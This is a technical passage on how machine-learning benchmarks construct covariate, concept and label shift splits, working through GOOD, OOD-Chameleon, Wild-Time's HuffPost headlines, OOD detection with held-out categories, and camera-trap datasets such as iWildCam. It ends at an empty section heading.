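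The two kinds of split are hard to compare by their drop in accuracy, because a concept split also raises the ID score. Accuracy on the digits is 77.3% with no shift and 90.0% on the concept split's ID test, where colour helps predict the digit. Colour had therefore added about 13 of the 47 points lost on the OOD test.

None of the nine specialised methods that Gui and colleagues tried was reliably better than ordinary training. Testing both shifts on the same attribute showed that a method can help with one and hurt with the other. On HIV molecules split by size, DIR, which tries to isolate the part of a graph that determines its label, raised the concept-shift score from 63.3 to 72.6 but lowered the covariate-shift score from 59.9 to 57.1.

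### Setting each shift by cell counts: OOD-Chameleon

Each GOOD split has a single severity of shift. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) uses thousands of small datasets with different amounts and mixtures of shift to train a model that predicts which training method will suit a new dataset. Its tool for generating them takes data with two classes and a two-valued attribute, such as cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors, and controls the shift by changing the number of examples in each of the four combinations of class and attribute.

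The tool shifts the training set and keeps the test set balanced, with equal numbers in all four cells. It defines three degrees of shift, each a share of the training set between 0 and 1:

- **Label shift (ℓ):** the share of cats.
- **Covariate shift (c):** the share of indoor pictures.
- **Spurious correlation (s):** the share of pictures in which class and attribute "agree", here cats indoors and dogs outdoors.

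A value of 0.5 means no shift. With n training examples, these definitions give four linear equations, whose solution is:

cats indoors = n(s + ℓ + c − 1)/2

dogs indoors = n(1 + c − s − ℓ)/2

cats outdoors = n(1 + ℓ − s − c)/2

dogs outdoors = n(1 + s − ℓ − c)/2

The table applies the formulas to 1,000 training pictures, raising one degree at a time to 0.8.

| Training set | Cats indoors | Dogs indoors | Cats outdoors | Dogs outdoors | ℓ | c | s |
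|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Label shift | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariate shift | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the covariate row, 80% of the pictures are indoors, but cats still make up half of the indoor pictures and half of the outdoor ones. In the label row, cats become more common, but half of the pictures of each species are still indoors. Drawing at random within a cell keeps the distribution of everything else about its pictures the same, just as drawing at random within a class keeps p(x|y) fixed. Anything that differs between indoor and outdoor pictures, such as the lighting, shifts when the share of indoor pictures does.

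The three degrees are not fully independent. Suppose a designer wants 80% cats and 80% indoor pictures. By the formula for dogs outdoors, s must then be at least 0.6, because a cell can't hold a negative number of pictures. The "no correlation" value of 0.5 is therefore impossible. It is also the wrong target here, because if species and place were statistically unrelated, 64% of the pictures would be cats indoors and 4% dogs outdoors, making s equal to 0.68. A value of 0.5 means "unrelated" only when at least one of the other two degrees is also 0.5.

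Small cells limit the design just as rare classes limit class-proportion sampling. Jiang and Teney made 720 datasets from CelebA, which has over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, but only 129 from a cat-and-dog collection, partly because some of its cells held too few pictures. Even the CelebA datasets had at most 1,000 training examples. The tool's definitions cover only two classes and two attribute values, and extending them to ten classes and five attribute values would require 50 cells.

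Jiang and Teney compared five training methods by their error rate in the worst cell. On CelebA, with features from a standard image network, using the best single method for every dataset gave an error of 49.8%. Their selector, which picks a method for each dataset, reduced this to 47.7%, and always picking the best method for each dataset would have reduced it to 44.9%. The gain is modest, but it supports the premise that different shifts call for different methods.

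*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses a similar design, separately varying the training proportions of three classes and the random noise added to the training inputs. It tests every model on the same 2,000 unshifted examples, so differences in score cannot come from a harder test set. Like OOD-Chameleon, this approach requires training a new model for every setting. Adding noise requires no recorded attribute, but it produces only one rather artificial change.

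### Data with no recorded attribute

If nobody has recorded an attribute, the designer can derive one from the inputs. Jiang and Teney grouped the pictures in each class by similarity and treated the groups as attribute values. With these inferred attributes, the selector picked a suitable method for 73.2% of the CelebA datasets, compared with 75.0% when it had the true attributes.

For tables of numbers, a common choice is the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, used it on four datasets, including census records. Their procedure is:

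1. Standardise each numerical column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Find the first principal component and project every row onto it, which gives row i a single number, z(i).
3. Give each row a score proportional to exp(γ(z(i) − b)), where b is the 60th percentile of the projected values.
4. Sample 40% of the rows for the test set, favouring high scores, and leave the rest for training and validation.

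The parameter γ sets the severity of the shift. At γ = 0 every row has the same score and the split is random. As γ grows, more of the test set comes from beyond the 60th percentile. The percentile doesn't affect the sampling, because exp(−γb) multiplies every score equally and cancels when the scores are normalised. The test set ends up beyond that point because 40% of the rows go into it. At γ = 10, which Havaldar and colleagues call a medium shift, each extra unit of z multiplies a row's score by about 22,000, so the procedure is already close to sorting the rows by z and taking the top 40%.

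#### Why the classes can move as well

The principal component is computed without the labels, but it can still be related to them. In census records, for example, it could easily combine age, education and working hours, which all help predict income.

Suppose a dataset has 500 rows each of classes A and B, and the 400 rows above the 60th percentile include 300 from A and 100 from B. With a large γ, those 400 rows become the test set. Class A then makes up 75% of the test set but a third of the remaining 600 rows, so the split introduces a large change in class frequencies that its designer didn't choose.

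The obvious fix is to repeat the sampling within each class. Taking the top 40% of each class puts 200 rows per class in the test set and leaves 300 per class for training. Havaldar and colleagues do something similar with demographic groups. They apply the biased sampling to one group and split the other at random, so only one group's inputs shift.

Sampling within each class makes selection depend on the label as well as the input. The cut-off is higher for A than for B. Between the two cut-offs, every row of B goes into the test set and every row of A stays in training, so a classifier that relied on z would learn the wrong answer for that band. The labelling rule for the full input, p(y|x), stays the same if the other columns determine the class with certainty, but it changes if the labels are noisy. When the component is related to the class, the designer can therefore hold either the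 labelling rule or the class frequencies fixed, but generally not both. A smaller γ reduces the problem, and a direction unrelated to the class avoids it.

### When the attribute predicts the class

GOOD's sorted splits depend on the same condition. Gui and colleagues justify their choice of attributes by saying that these should not determine the label, but an attribute can help predict the label without determining it. For instance, they split computer science papers by year when the task is to predict the subject area, and subjects grow and shrink over time. They accept that irrelevant features are hard to separate strictly from associated ones, but maintain that a few associated features would not affect the benchmarking. That may be reasonable for ranking methods, but it does not justify attributing the whole loss in performance to covariate shift.

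Counting the classes at each value of the attribute before splitting shows whether the split will also change the class balance. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) did this on three datasets for splits based on a node's position in its graph. Splitting by a node's popularity hardly changed the class balance, splitting by the density of its surroundings changed it more, and splitting by distance from a chosen node changed it most. The distance split also caused the largest average loss of accuracy, about 14%, and some of that loss may come from the change in class balance. The paper argues that pure covariate or concept shifts rarely occur in practice, and that GOOD's method achieves them properly only with synthetic data or added synthetic features.

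*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) provides a clear example of an attribute that fails the test. Its dataset contains 20,297 passages of extreme speech from four countries. Converted to percentages, the label counts are:

| | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 93.4 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Germany | 52.9 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| India | 44.4 | 28.4 | 27.2 |
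| Kenya | 65.4 | 19.8 | 14.8 |

Training on Brazil, India and Kenya and testing on Germany would change the class frequencies, even if the designer called the split a covariate shift. The share of dangerous speech would fall from 15.4% to 0.3%, and the share of exclusionary speech would rise from 16.7% to 46.8%. The Hellinger distance between the two sets of class frequencies is 0.31, nearly as large as the distance from cutting class A from 50% to 10% in the earlier two-class example.

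The labelling rule may also change here, because the country is not part of the text. Molecule size is computed from the input, so a split by size keeps p(y|x) fixed even if small molecules are less often active. A country, a reviewer or a hospital can affect the label in ways the input does not show. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a split of customer reviews by reviewer, in which reviewers differ in vocabulary, sentence length and how they assign stars. If two reviewers write the same words and give different ratings, the split includes some concept shift.

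A change in class proportions cannot explain the fall in AUROC on the HIV molecules, because AUROC does not depend on those proportions. The evidence is weaker for another molecular dataset in GOOD, where average precision fell from 33.5 to 16.9 under a scaffold split. Average precision falls when positive examples become rarer, and only 1.4% of the labels were positive to begin with.

Ye and colleagues suggest reweighting the examples when class frequencies differ. This works as long as every class has enough examples in every domain. Germany has only 16 passages of dangerous speech, so each would have to count as 48 passages to match the training proportions.

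## Dropping rare classes: news headlines in Wild-Time

Reweighting could not make up for having only 16 German passages in a class, and many designers would remove such a class before making the split. A rare class is one with too few examples to measure, or one present in too few domains to appear on both sides of the split. News headlines are a good example of the options because two groups of researchers treated the smaller categories of the same collection differently.

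### The headline task

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi et al., 2022) contains five datasets that change naturally over time. One consists of headlines from HuffPost, an American news site, and the task is to predict each article's category. Each year is a domain. The classifier trains on headlines from 2012 to 2015, and the OOD test set covers 2016 to 2018. In the Tech category, for example, one training headline is about an app that failed Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and one test headline is about a Tesla crash that may have involved Autopilot.

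The headlines come from a larger collection described in Misra's *News Category Dataset* (2022). Yao and colleagues kept only the categories that appear in every year, which reduced 41 categories to 11: Black Voices, Business, Comedy, Crime, Entertainment, Impact, Queer Voices, Science, Sports, Tech and Travel. They set aside a random 10% of each training year as the ID test set. The resulting splits have 35,558 headlines for training, 3,948 for the ID test and 24,397 for the OOD test.

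One sentence in the paper gives the period as 2012 to 2022, apparently by mistake. The yearly counts stop at 2018 and add up to 63,907, the total that Yao and colleagues give for the task. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025), which reuses the task, also dates it from 2012 to 2018. Misra's collection runs to September 2022, but only about 10,000 of its 210,294 headlines are from after May 2018, because HuffPost stopped keeping an extensive archive. The task has only 3,890 headlines from 2018, compared with 13,140 from 2015. Misra recommends using only 2012 to 2017 to study change over time.

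### What the rule removes and what it leaves

The rule removed 30 categories and about two thirds of the headlines, many of them from large categories. Six of the ten largest categories in Misra's counts are missing from the 11 that remain, including the two largest, Politics (35,602 articles) and Wellness (17,945). If Yao and colleagues applied their rule as described, each of these six must have been absent in at least one year. This fits Misra's observation that HuffPost concentrated on wellness, parenting and beauty in 2013 but had turned to politics, world news and entertainment by 2017.

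A category fails the rule if HuffPost introduced it after 2012, closed it before 2018 or renamed it in between. Keeping a category introduced in 2016 would put an unseen class in the test set, and keeping one closed in 2014 would give the classifier a label that is never correct in the test years. Renaming causes a concept shift, because the same article would get a different label. Misra's list includes Arts, Arts & Culture and Culture & Arts, which look like successive names for one category, although Misra does not say so. Merging them would have kept 3,922 articles, but it would have required a judgment that the three names mean the same thing.

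The proportions of the remaining 11 categories can still change under this rule. Yao and colleagues plot these changes and treat them as part of the natural shift they want to study. The headline task therefore mixes covariate shift and label shift, and they do not claim that it isolates either one.

Some concept shift may also remain, because the label records where HuffPost published an article, and editors can change where they put similar stories. The story about Romney's app, for example, could have gone under Politics. There is a clearer example in another Wild-Time task, in which a model predicts the subject category of arXiv preprints from their titles. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" was originally a popular keyword in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. Removing categories that appear or disappear over time would not fix this,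 because the shift is between two established fields.

### How much accuracy falls

Yao and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the headlines. The table gives its accuracy in percent. The OOD averages weight each year equally, so 2018 makes up a third of the score even though it has only 16% of the test headlines.

| Training years | Test years | Average accuracy | Worst year |
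|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 2012–2015, held out | 79.4 | – |
| 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| All years | 2016–2018 | 78.1 | 76.9 |

Accuracy fell by 9 points, and most of the loss seems to come from having no training data from the later years, rather than from the later headlines being harder. In the last row, a model trained on all the years did almost as well on 2016–2018 as the original model did on its own period. This comparison is fair only if the combined training data excluded the test headlines, which the paper's description doesn't make clear.

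Yao and colleagues tried splits that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period, and the 9-point drop comes from the one with the largest gap between ID and OOD accuracy. The headlines cover only seven years, which left about three places to split them, so this choice probably did not exaggerate the drop much. The researchers also required every dataset in the benchmark to show a substantial drop, so Wild-Time cannot be used to estimate how often the passage of time harms a classifier.

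It is unclear how much of the drop comes from changing class proportions. If the classifier's recall were 90% on an easy group of categories and 60% on a hard group, the easy group's share would have to fall from 65% to 35% to lower accuracy by 9 points by itself. That would be a big change, but HuffPost's coverage did change a lot. Weighting the ID recall on each category by the test proportions would give a rough answer, as the ID test set averages about 360 headlines per category.

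None of the specialised training methods narrowed the gap much. The 11 methods that Yao and colleagues tried on the headlines, including ordinary training, scored between 69.4% and 71.2% in the later years.

Madaan and colleagues returned to the task in 2025, training up to each year in turn and testing on the next three years. A classifier trained on all the headlines so far averaged 69.4%, with 66.5% in the worst year, while one updated on each new year's headlines averaged 70.6%, with 67.7% in the worst year. No method consistently beat the updated model across their datasets, but its lead on the headlines was only 1.2 points, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.8 points. They used DistilBERT again, so we can't tell from their results how larger models would perform.

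### Why rare classes spoil a covariate split

Suppose a dataset has 20 domains and its designer holds out 10 at random for testing. If a class occurs in only two domains, the chance that both are held out, leaving the class with no training examples, is 10/20 × 9/19 = 90/380, or about 24%. It is equally likely that both go into training, leaving the class with no test examples.

| Domains containing the class | Chance it is unseen in training | Chance it is on one side only |
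|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 24% | 47% |
| 3 | 11% | 21% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% |

With 30 classes that each occur in two domains, we should expect about seven to be unseen in training. Animal species that appear at only a few camera traps cause this problem too. Holding out fewer domains makes a class less likely to be unseen in training but more likely to be absent from the test set. If the designer holds out 5 of the 20 domains, those chances are 5% and 55% for a two-domain class.

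In a split by time, chance doesn't come into it. Any category that HuffPost introduced in 2016 would certainly be unseen in training.

A drop in score caused by unseen classes can easily be mistaken for covariate shift. If a classifier labels 80% of examples from known classes correctly and 5% of the test set belongs to unseen classes, accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, even if the known classes haven't changed. Macro recall can fall further. If 5 of 40 classes are unseen, it drops from 80% to 70%, however few examples those classes have.

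A class that occurs in both the ID and OOD data can still have too few examples to measure its accuracy precisely. If the classifier's true accuracy on a class is 0.8, ten test examples give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 points. A hundred examples give 4 points. Measuring a drop requires both an ID and an OOD score, so the drop has a larger standard error than either score alone. For a 9-point drop in one class to exceed two standard errors, each side would need about 180 examples. It would need more if examples from one domain resemble each other, as several headlines about one event would.

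This noise carries over into macro scores. For example, if 20 classes each have a true recall of 0.8, and 15 of them have 1,000 test examples each while the other 5 have 10 each, the standard error of macro recall is 1.4 points. It falls to 0.3 points when the five small classes are dropped. Nearly all of the noise comes from those five classes, which contain only 50 of the 15,050 examples.

### Choosing a removal rule

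The simplest rule for dropping rare classes is a minimum count. Before Yao and colleagues used the headlines, Misra had removed every category with fewer than 1,000 articles so that the skew would not affect models trained on the data. The smallest remaining category, Education, has 1,014 articles, and Politics has 35 times as many. A minimum count makes scores less noisy, but it doesn't remove a large class that occurs on only one side of the split.

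Requiring a class to appear in every domain, as Yao and colleagues did, solves that problem however the domains are split. This suited Wild-Time, whose second kind of evaluation moves the split forward year by year. But the rule becomes stricter as the number of domains grows. If a class has a 95% chance of appearing in each domain, independently of the others, it has a 70% chance of appearing in all of 7 domains but only an 8% chance of appearing in all of 50.

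A more lenient rule keeps only the classes that have at least one example in both the training and test sets. Designers who combine separate datasets often have little choice but to use it. The rule has to be reapplied whenever the split changes.

The table applies these rules to four invented classes in a dataset with 20 domains, half for training and half for testing.

| Class | At least 1,000 examples | In every domain | On both sides |
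|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 examples, all in test domains | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| 40 examples, two in each domain | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| 3,000 examples, spread over 18 domains | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| 12 examples, in one training and one test domain | Drop | Drop | Keep |

Only the class with 3,000 examples is useful for measuring covariate shift. Requiring a minimum total count and presence on both sides of the split would keep it and drop the other three. Requiring presence in every domain would instead drop it and keep the class with 40 examples. A minimum count for each side would be safer than a minimum total, because nearly all of a class's examples could be on one side.

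*scTab* (Fischer, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) set a minimum for both the number of examples and the number of domains in each class. In its benchmark, a classifier identifies a human cell's type from the activity of its genes and is tested on cells from new donors. Fischer and colleagues removed cell types with fewer than 5,000 cells or fewer than 30 donors, and said they did so to measure how well classifiers generalise to unseen donors. This left 164 types and 22.2 million cells from 5,052 donors. Requiring every type to be present in every donor would have been impractical, but 30 donors is enough. If a random fifth of donors went into the test set, a type with 30 donors would have only about a 0.1% chance of being absent from it. Fischer and colleagues warn that smaller datasets would need different thresholds.

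Another option is to fix the number of classes in advance. *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data* describes a collection of 483,152 cells in 177 types, many of them rare. One version keeps only the 20 most common types in the liver, lung and blood, which leaves 184,450 cells. This is convenient, but the size of the smallest class then depends on the collection, and some classes may occur in too few domains.

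### What discarding classes costs

Removing classes usually makes the task easier. A random guess is right 9% of the time with 11 categories, compared with 2% with 41, and the classifier no longer has to tell Arts & Culture from Culture & Arts. The 79.4% accuracy on held-out headlines is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would sort everything HuffPost published.

In the cell benchmark, the types that the classifier got wrong tended to have few cells, even after the rarest types had been removed. Lowering the thresholds would therefore probably have reduced the macro F1 of 0.83. But some types with fewer than 10,000 cells, especially those from the central nervous system, had F1 scores of 0.9 or more, apparently because their patterns of gene activity are distinctive. A count threshold removes rare classes whether they are easy or hard to classify.

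Merging classes avoids throwing away data but makes the task easier. When Fischer and colleagues grouped their 164 types into 31 broader ones, macro F1 rose to 0.90.

A more serious problem is that the benchmark provides no evidence about the missing classes, which may be the ones users care about most. A news organisation would want to know how well a model classifies politics headlines, the largest category in the collection, and what happens when editors introduce a new category, a case the Wild-Time rule excludes by design. The remaining classes may also be unusually stable. If the categories that HuffPost closed or renamed had been changing faster than the others, the 9-point drop understates the effect of time on the full collection.

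The rule also relies on hindsight, because a developer building a classifier in 2015 could not have known which 11 categories would still exist in 2018. Wild-Time's preprint classification task avoids this problem by keeping all 172 subject categories. Accuracy on that task fell from 53.8% to 45.9%, but any category that appeared or disappeared during the period could have contributed to the drop.

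### Rare classes as a separate test set

A designer can gather the smaller classes into an unseen-class test set instead of discarding them. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), Arora, Huang and He trained on the five most frequent categories of HuffPost headlines and used the other 36 as OOD data. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reused this design, with 8,684 ID and 11,402 OOD test headlines. Politics, which Wild-Time drops, is a known class in this design, but Sports and Science, which are known classes in Wild-Time, are unseen.

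A classifier can't predict a class it wasn't trained on, so its accuracy on the 36 categories would be zero. Arora and colleagues instead measured how well detectors could flag headlines from those categories. One detector flagged headlines when the classifier's confidence in its top prediction was low, and had an AUROC of 0.79. Another flagged headlines to which a language model trained on the five known categories assigned low probability, and had an AUROC of only 0.60.

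The second detector's weak result is a good sign for the purity of the split. The same kind of detector scored between 0.68 and 0.99 on 12 pairs of datasets chosen for their differences in source or style, such as film reviews and business reviews. The 36 unseen categories evidently differ less from the known ones in general style, as we would hope, since all the headlines come from one website.

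Arora and colleagues also estimated the best score a detector could achieve by training a simple word-based classifier directly on known and unseen headlines. The classifier scored 0.72, compared with at least 0.97 on the pairs that differed in source or style, which also suggests that the two groups of headlines use similar vocabulary. But the confidence-based detector scored higher than 0.72, so a stronger classifier might well have found more differences.

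The main weakness of the design is that rare categories can differ from common ones in more than frequency:

- **Time:** HuffPost's mix of categories changed over the years, so the known and unseen headlines may come from different periods. A detector could pick up on old news stories rather than new categories.
- **Meaning:** Some unseen categories overlap with known ones. By Misra's counts, Wellness would be among the top five and Healthy Living among the other 36. A classifier that confidently files a Healthy Living headline under Wellness has made a sensible choice, but the test counts it as a missed detection.

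The overlap in meaning is part of a wider problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on classifiers measure whether the classifier is uncertain or its internal features are unusual, rather than whether an input belongs to a new class. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's features had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, because the network's training never required it to separate dogs from cats. A low AUROC on a held-out class may therefore mean only that the class resembles a known one.

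Arora and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by starting with the 40 most frequent headline categories as known classes and moving them to the unseen group ten at a time. The confidence-based detector improved as more categories moved. But each step also left the classifier with fewer categories to tell apart and fewer headlines to learn from, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the larger shift.

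Choosing the unseen classes by something other than frequency would remove one of these confounds. Arora and colleagues divided a collection of Wikipedia articles in 14 classes by class number, taking the first four as known and the other ten as unseen. With the headlines, a designer could draw the unseen categories at random from across the range of sizes and compare known and unseen headlines from the same year. Near-duplicate categories such as Wellness and Healthy Living would still have to be merged, or be both known or both unseen.

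## Known species at new locations: camera-trap benchmarks

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they sense heat or movement. They want a classifier trained at some locations to recognise the same species at others. Pictures from one camera share a background, a viewing angle and a pattern of lighting, which makes location an obvious choice of domain for a covariate-shift split. But the mix of animals also differs between locations, so splitting by location introduces label shift too.

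### Caltech Camera Traps-20: one region, whole locations held out

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tried to keep the species the same by limiting the region. They chose 20 camera locations at random from the American Southwest, where the same plants and animals occur throughout. This gave them 57,868 images in 15 classes, plus a class for empty pictures. Some classes are single species, such as coyotes, and others are groups, such as birds. They split the images as follows:

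1. Hold out nine locations, chosen at random, as the OOD test set (23,275 images), and one more for OOD validation (1,725 images).
2. At the other ten locations, use pictures from odd-numbered days as the ID test set (15,827 images).
3. Use pictures from even-numbered days for training (13,553 images) and ID validation (3,484 images), without dividing any burst of pictures between the two.

Alternating the days keeps seasonal shifts out of the baseline, because the training and ID test sets cover the same seasons. Beery and colleagues found that if they split the known locations at a single date, the vegetation and the species frequencies changed with the seasons. But with alternating days, an ID test picture may show the same animal in the same weather as a training picture from the day before. The ID error is therefore probably lower than an ecologist would see at the same camera a year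 later, which widens the gap between known and new locations.

Beery and colleagues trained Inception-v3, a standard image network at the time, on whole images and on crops around each animal. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, excluding empty images. In the last row, the classifier's most confident answer in a burst counts for the whole burst.

| Input | Known locations | New locations | Difference |
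|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.06 | 41.04 | 21.98 |
| Cropped animals | 8.14 | 19.56 | 11.42 |
| Cropped animals, by burst | 7.06 | 15.77 | 8.71 |

Error more than doubled at new locations in every row. Cropping removes most of the background and roughly halved the increase in percentage points, but the ratio of error at new locations to error at familiar ones rose from 2.2 to 2.4. Background therefore can't fully explain the increase. Crops from different cameras still differ in lighting and viewing angle, and some cameras use infrared at night while others use a white flash.

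More images from the same ten locations would not have helped much. In separate runs, accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images and 83.4% with all of them.

### Similar totals, different animals at each location

Beery and colleagues considered whether a change in class frequencies might explain the gap. They plotted the species distributions of the two test sets, found them similar overall, and concluded that class frequencies were probably not responsible.

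The argument is sound for the direct effect, because if two test sets have the same class frequencies, any difference in accuracy must come from recall. But the evidence is only a visual comparison, and Beery and colleagues did not calculate how much of the gap the remaining differences in class frequencies could explain.

There is also an indirect effect that doesn't appear in the totals. Beery and colleagues plotted each location separately and found that every one had its own mix of species. Suppose one known location has 90% coyotes and 10% bobcats, and another has the reverse. A classifier that recognised only the two backgrounds would be right 90% of the time at these locations, but only about half the time at new ones, where the backgrounds are no help. The totals would still be the same if coyotes made up half of both test sets.

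This can still be a covariate shift, because the labelling rule has not changed. But performance drops because the association between place and species no longer holds, much like the correlation shift described by Ye and colleagues. This can happen even if coyotes look the same at the new location. The smaller gap on cropped images fits this explanation, although cropping also removes the need to find the animal.

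Another possibility is that the nine new locations are harder. *WildIng* (2026) offers a rough check because it includes results for CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, without any further training on camera-trap pictures. For CLIP, the "known" locations are as new as the others. It got 39.1% right at the known locations and 34.7% at the new ones. The new locations seem somewhat harder, but this 4.4-point difference is much too small to explain a 22-point gap.

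### iWildCam: many regions and 182 classes

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, made different choices when they prepared a camera-trap dataset for their benchmark of ten natural shifts. Their version of iWildCam has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries. It has 182 classes, one of which is for empty pictures and covers about a third of the images. The split has five parts:

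| Part | Cameras | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| ID validation | from the training cameras, on other days | 7,314 |
| ID test | from the training cameras, on other days | 8,154 |
| OOD validation | 32 new cameras | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 new cameras | 42,791 |

Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random and removed test images of any class missing from the training set. This prevents unseen classes in the test set, but species frequencies still change along with the backgrounds. The most common animals include the ocellated turkey, from Central America, and the impala, from Africa, and no single camera trap would photograph both in the wild. Moving a few cameras between the training and test sets can therefore change the class proportions considerably. Koh and colleagues include animal frequencies in the shift they want to study,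 so they do not present the split as pure covariate shift.

Location and species are strongly linked. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) reports between 1 and 24 of the 182 classes at each camera, and fewer than five at half of the cameras. A classifier that recognises the background can therefore rule out nearly every class without using the animal's appearance, but it cannot do this at a new camera.

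Irie and colleagues suggest that the link could also cause problems for training methods that group examples by camera. In earlier tests by Koh and colleagues, three methods that use camera labels scored 32.8, 23.9 and 15.1 in OOD macro F1, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. Irie and colleagues caution that the causal connection needs further study.

### What macro F1 protects and what it costs

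Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 as the main metric because rare and endangered species are often the most important to monitor. A classifier can have high accuracy without recognising any of them, especially when a third of the pictures are empty.

Because macro F1 counts every class equally, a few images can also move the score. Suppose a species has two images in the ID test set and two in the OOD test set, and the classifier recognises all four but also mislabels one in every 5,000 other images as that species. In the ID test set, this gives about 1.6 false positives and an F1 of about 0.71. The OOD test set is five times as large, so the same error rate gives about 8.6 false positives and an F1 of about 0.32.

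In this example, the pictures are no harder to classify at the new cameras, but the species makes up a smaller share of the test set. With 100 classes present, this one species would lower macro F1 by 0.4 points, and a dozen like it would lower it by nearly 5. A good deal of a drop in macro F1 on iWildCam can therefore come from label shift. The average also covers only the classes present in each set, so the ID and OOD scores do not cover exactly the same species.

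The table shows how ResNet-50, another standard image network, did in the tests by Koh and colleagues. All scores are percentages.

| Evaluation set | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| ID test | 75.7 | 47.0 |
| OOD validation | 62.7 | 37.4 |
| OOD test | 71.6 | 31.0 |

Accuracy fell by 4.1 points between the ID and OOD test sets, but accuracy on the two ID sets differs by 6.8 points, even though they come from the same cameras. The accuracy drop is therefore poor evidence of a shift. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) found no loss of accuracy on the OOD sets. The 16-point drop in macro F1 is stronger evidence, because it is much larger than the differences between sets of the same kind.

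The OOD validation and test sets rank in opposite orders on accuracy and macro F1. Koh and colleagues attribute the differences partly to class balance, including the share of empty pictures at each camera. These differences make it hard to use one set of new cameras to choose a model for another. Irie and colleagues compared two saved versions of a model, one with the best OOD validation accuracy and one with the best macro F1. The first scored higher on the OOD validation set (66.6% against 64.1%), but the second scored slightly higher on the OOD test set (69.0% against 68.6%).

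### A harder test set or a real shift?

A gap between ID and OOD scores can overstate the effect of a shift if the new domains are harder in themselves. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat fields. Counting heads of wheat is harder where the plants grow close together, even for a model trained in the same region. They describe three comparisons that deal with this problem to different degrees:

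- **Train-to-train** uses one model, trained on the training domains, and compares its scores on held-out data from those domains and on the OOD test set. This is cheap, but the two test sets may differ in difficulty.
- **Test-to-test** trains a second model on data from the test domains and evaluates both models on the same OOD test set. The difficulty is then identical, but a fair comparison needs as much labelled data from the test domains as from the training domains.
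- **Mixed-to-test** trains the second model on a mixture of both kinds of domain and again evaluates both models on the same test data. This needs less new data, but the second model has to fit both distributions and may do worse than one trained on the test domains alone.

Koh and colleagues used the mixed comparison on tissue slides from a new hospital. Moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the loss therefore came from a lack of similar training data, not from the slides being too hard to classify.

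For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues ran only the train-to-train comparison, reasoning that the known and new cameras should be about equally difficult because they had divided many cameras at random. This is true on average, but the number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. A camera with 8,494 images would make up a fifth of the OOD test set, so 48 cameras can provide much less information than they would if each had the same number of images. Koh and colleagues expect the gap in macro F1 to persist in a stricter comparison, but they leave measuring its size to future work.

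CLIP again provides a rough check. Without further training, its macro F1 is 8.7 on the ID test set and 11.0 on the OOD test set, according to *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). This gives no sign that the new cameras are harder, though scores this low are weak evidence.

### Scores in 2026

According to the WILDS website, a later update to iWildCam added unlabelled data but left the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so scores from different years are comparable. The table compares the original result with more recent ones for a mid-sized version of CLIP. StarFT and SAE-FT are training methods designed to preserve what CLIP learned before it was trained on camera-trap pictures.

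| Model | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training (2020) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ordinary training | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 |
| CLIP, StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | 13.0 |
| CLIP, SAE-FT (2026) | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 |

Starting from CLIP narrowed the gap by more than 4 points and hardly changed the ID score. The newer training methods improved little on this. SAE-FT's OOD score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, so its lead over StarFT may be due to chance. Results with a larger network varied more, and *AutoFT* (2024) improved on the best earlier method by 6.0 points of OOD macro F1.

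Much higher scores are possible on narrower tasks. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a regional model with a macro F1 of 0.991 on held-out crops and 0.902 on datasets from elsewhere. The drop reflects both the new datasets and the use of whole images, in which a separate detector had to find the animal first. With the detector included, the model's F1 on its own held-out images was 0.916, although this score was calculated per box rather than per image.

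The same evaluation accounts for uneven cameras by resampling whole camera sites to compute its confidence intervals. This allows for the similarity between pictures from the same site.

### One camera over time

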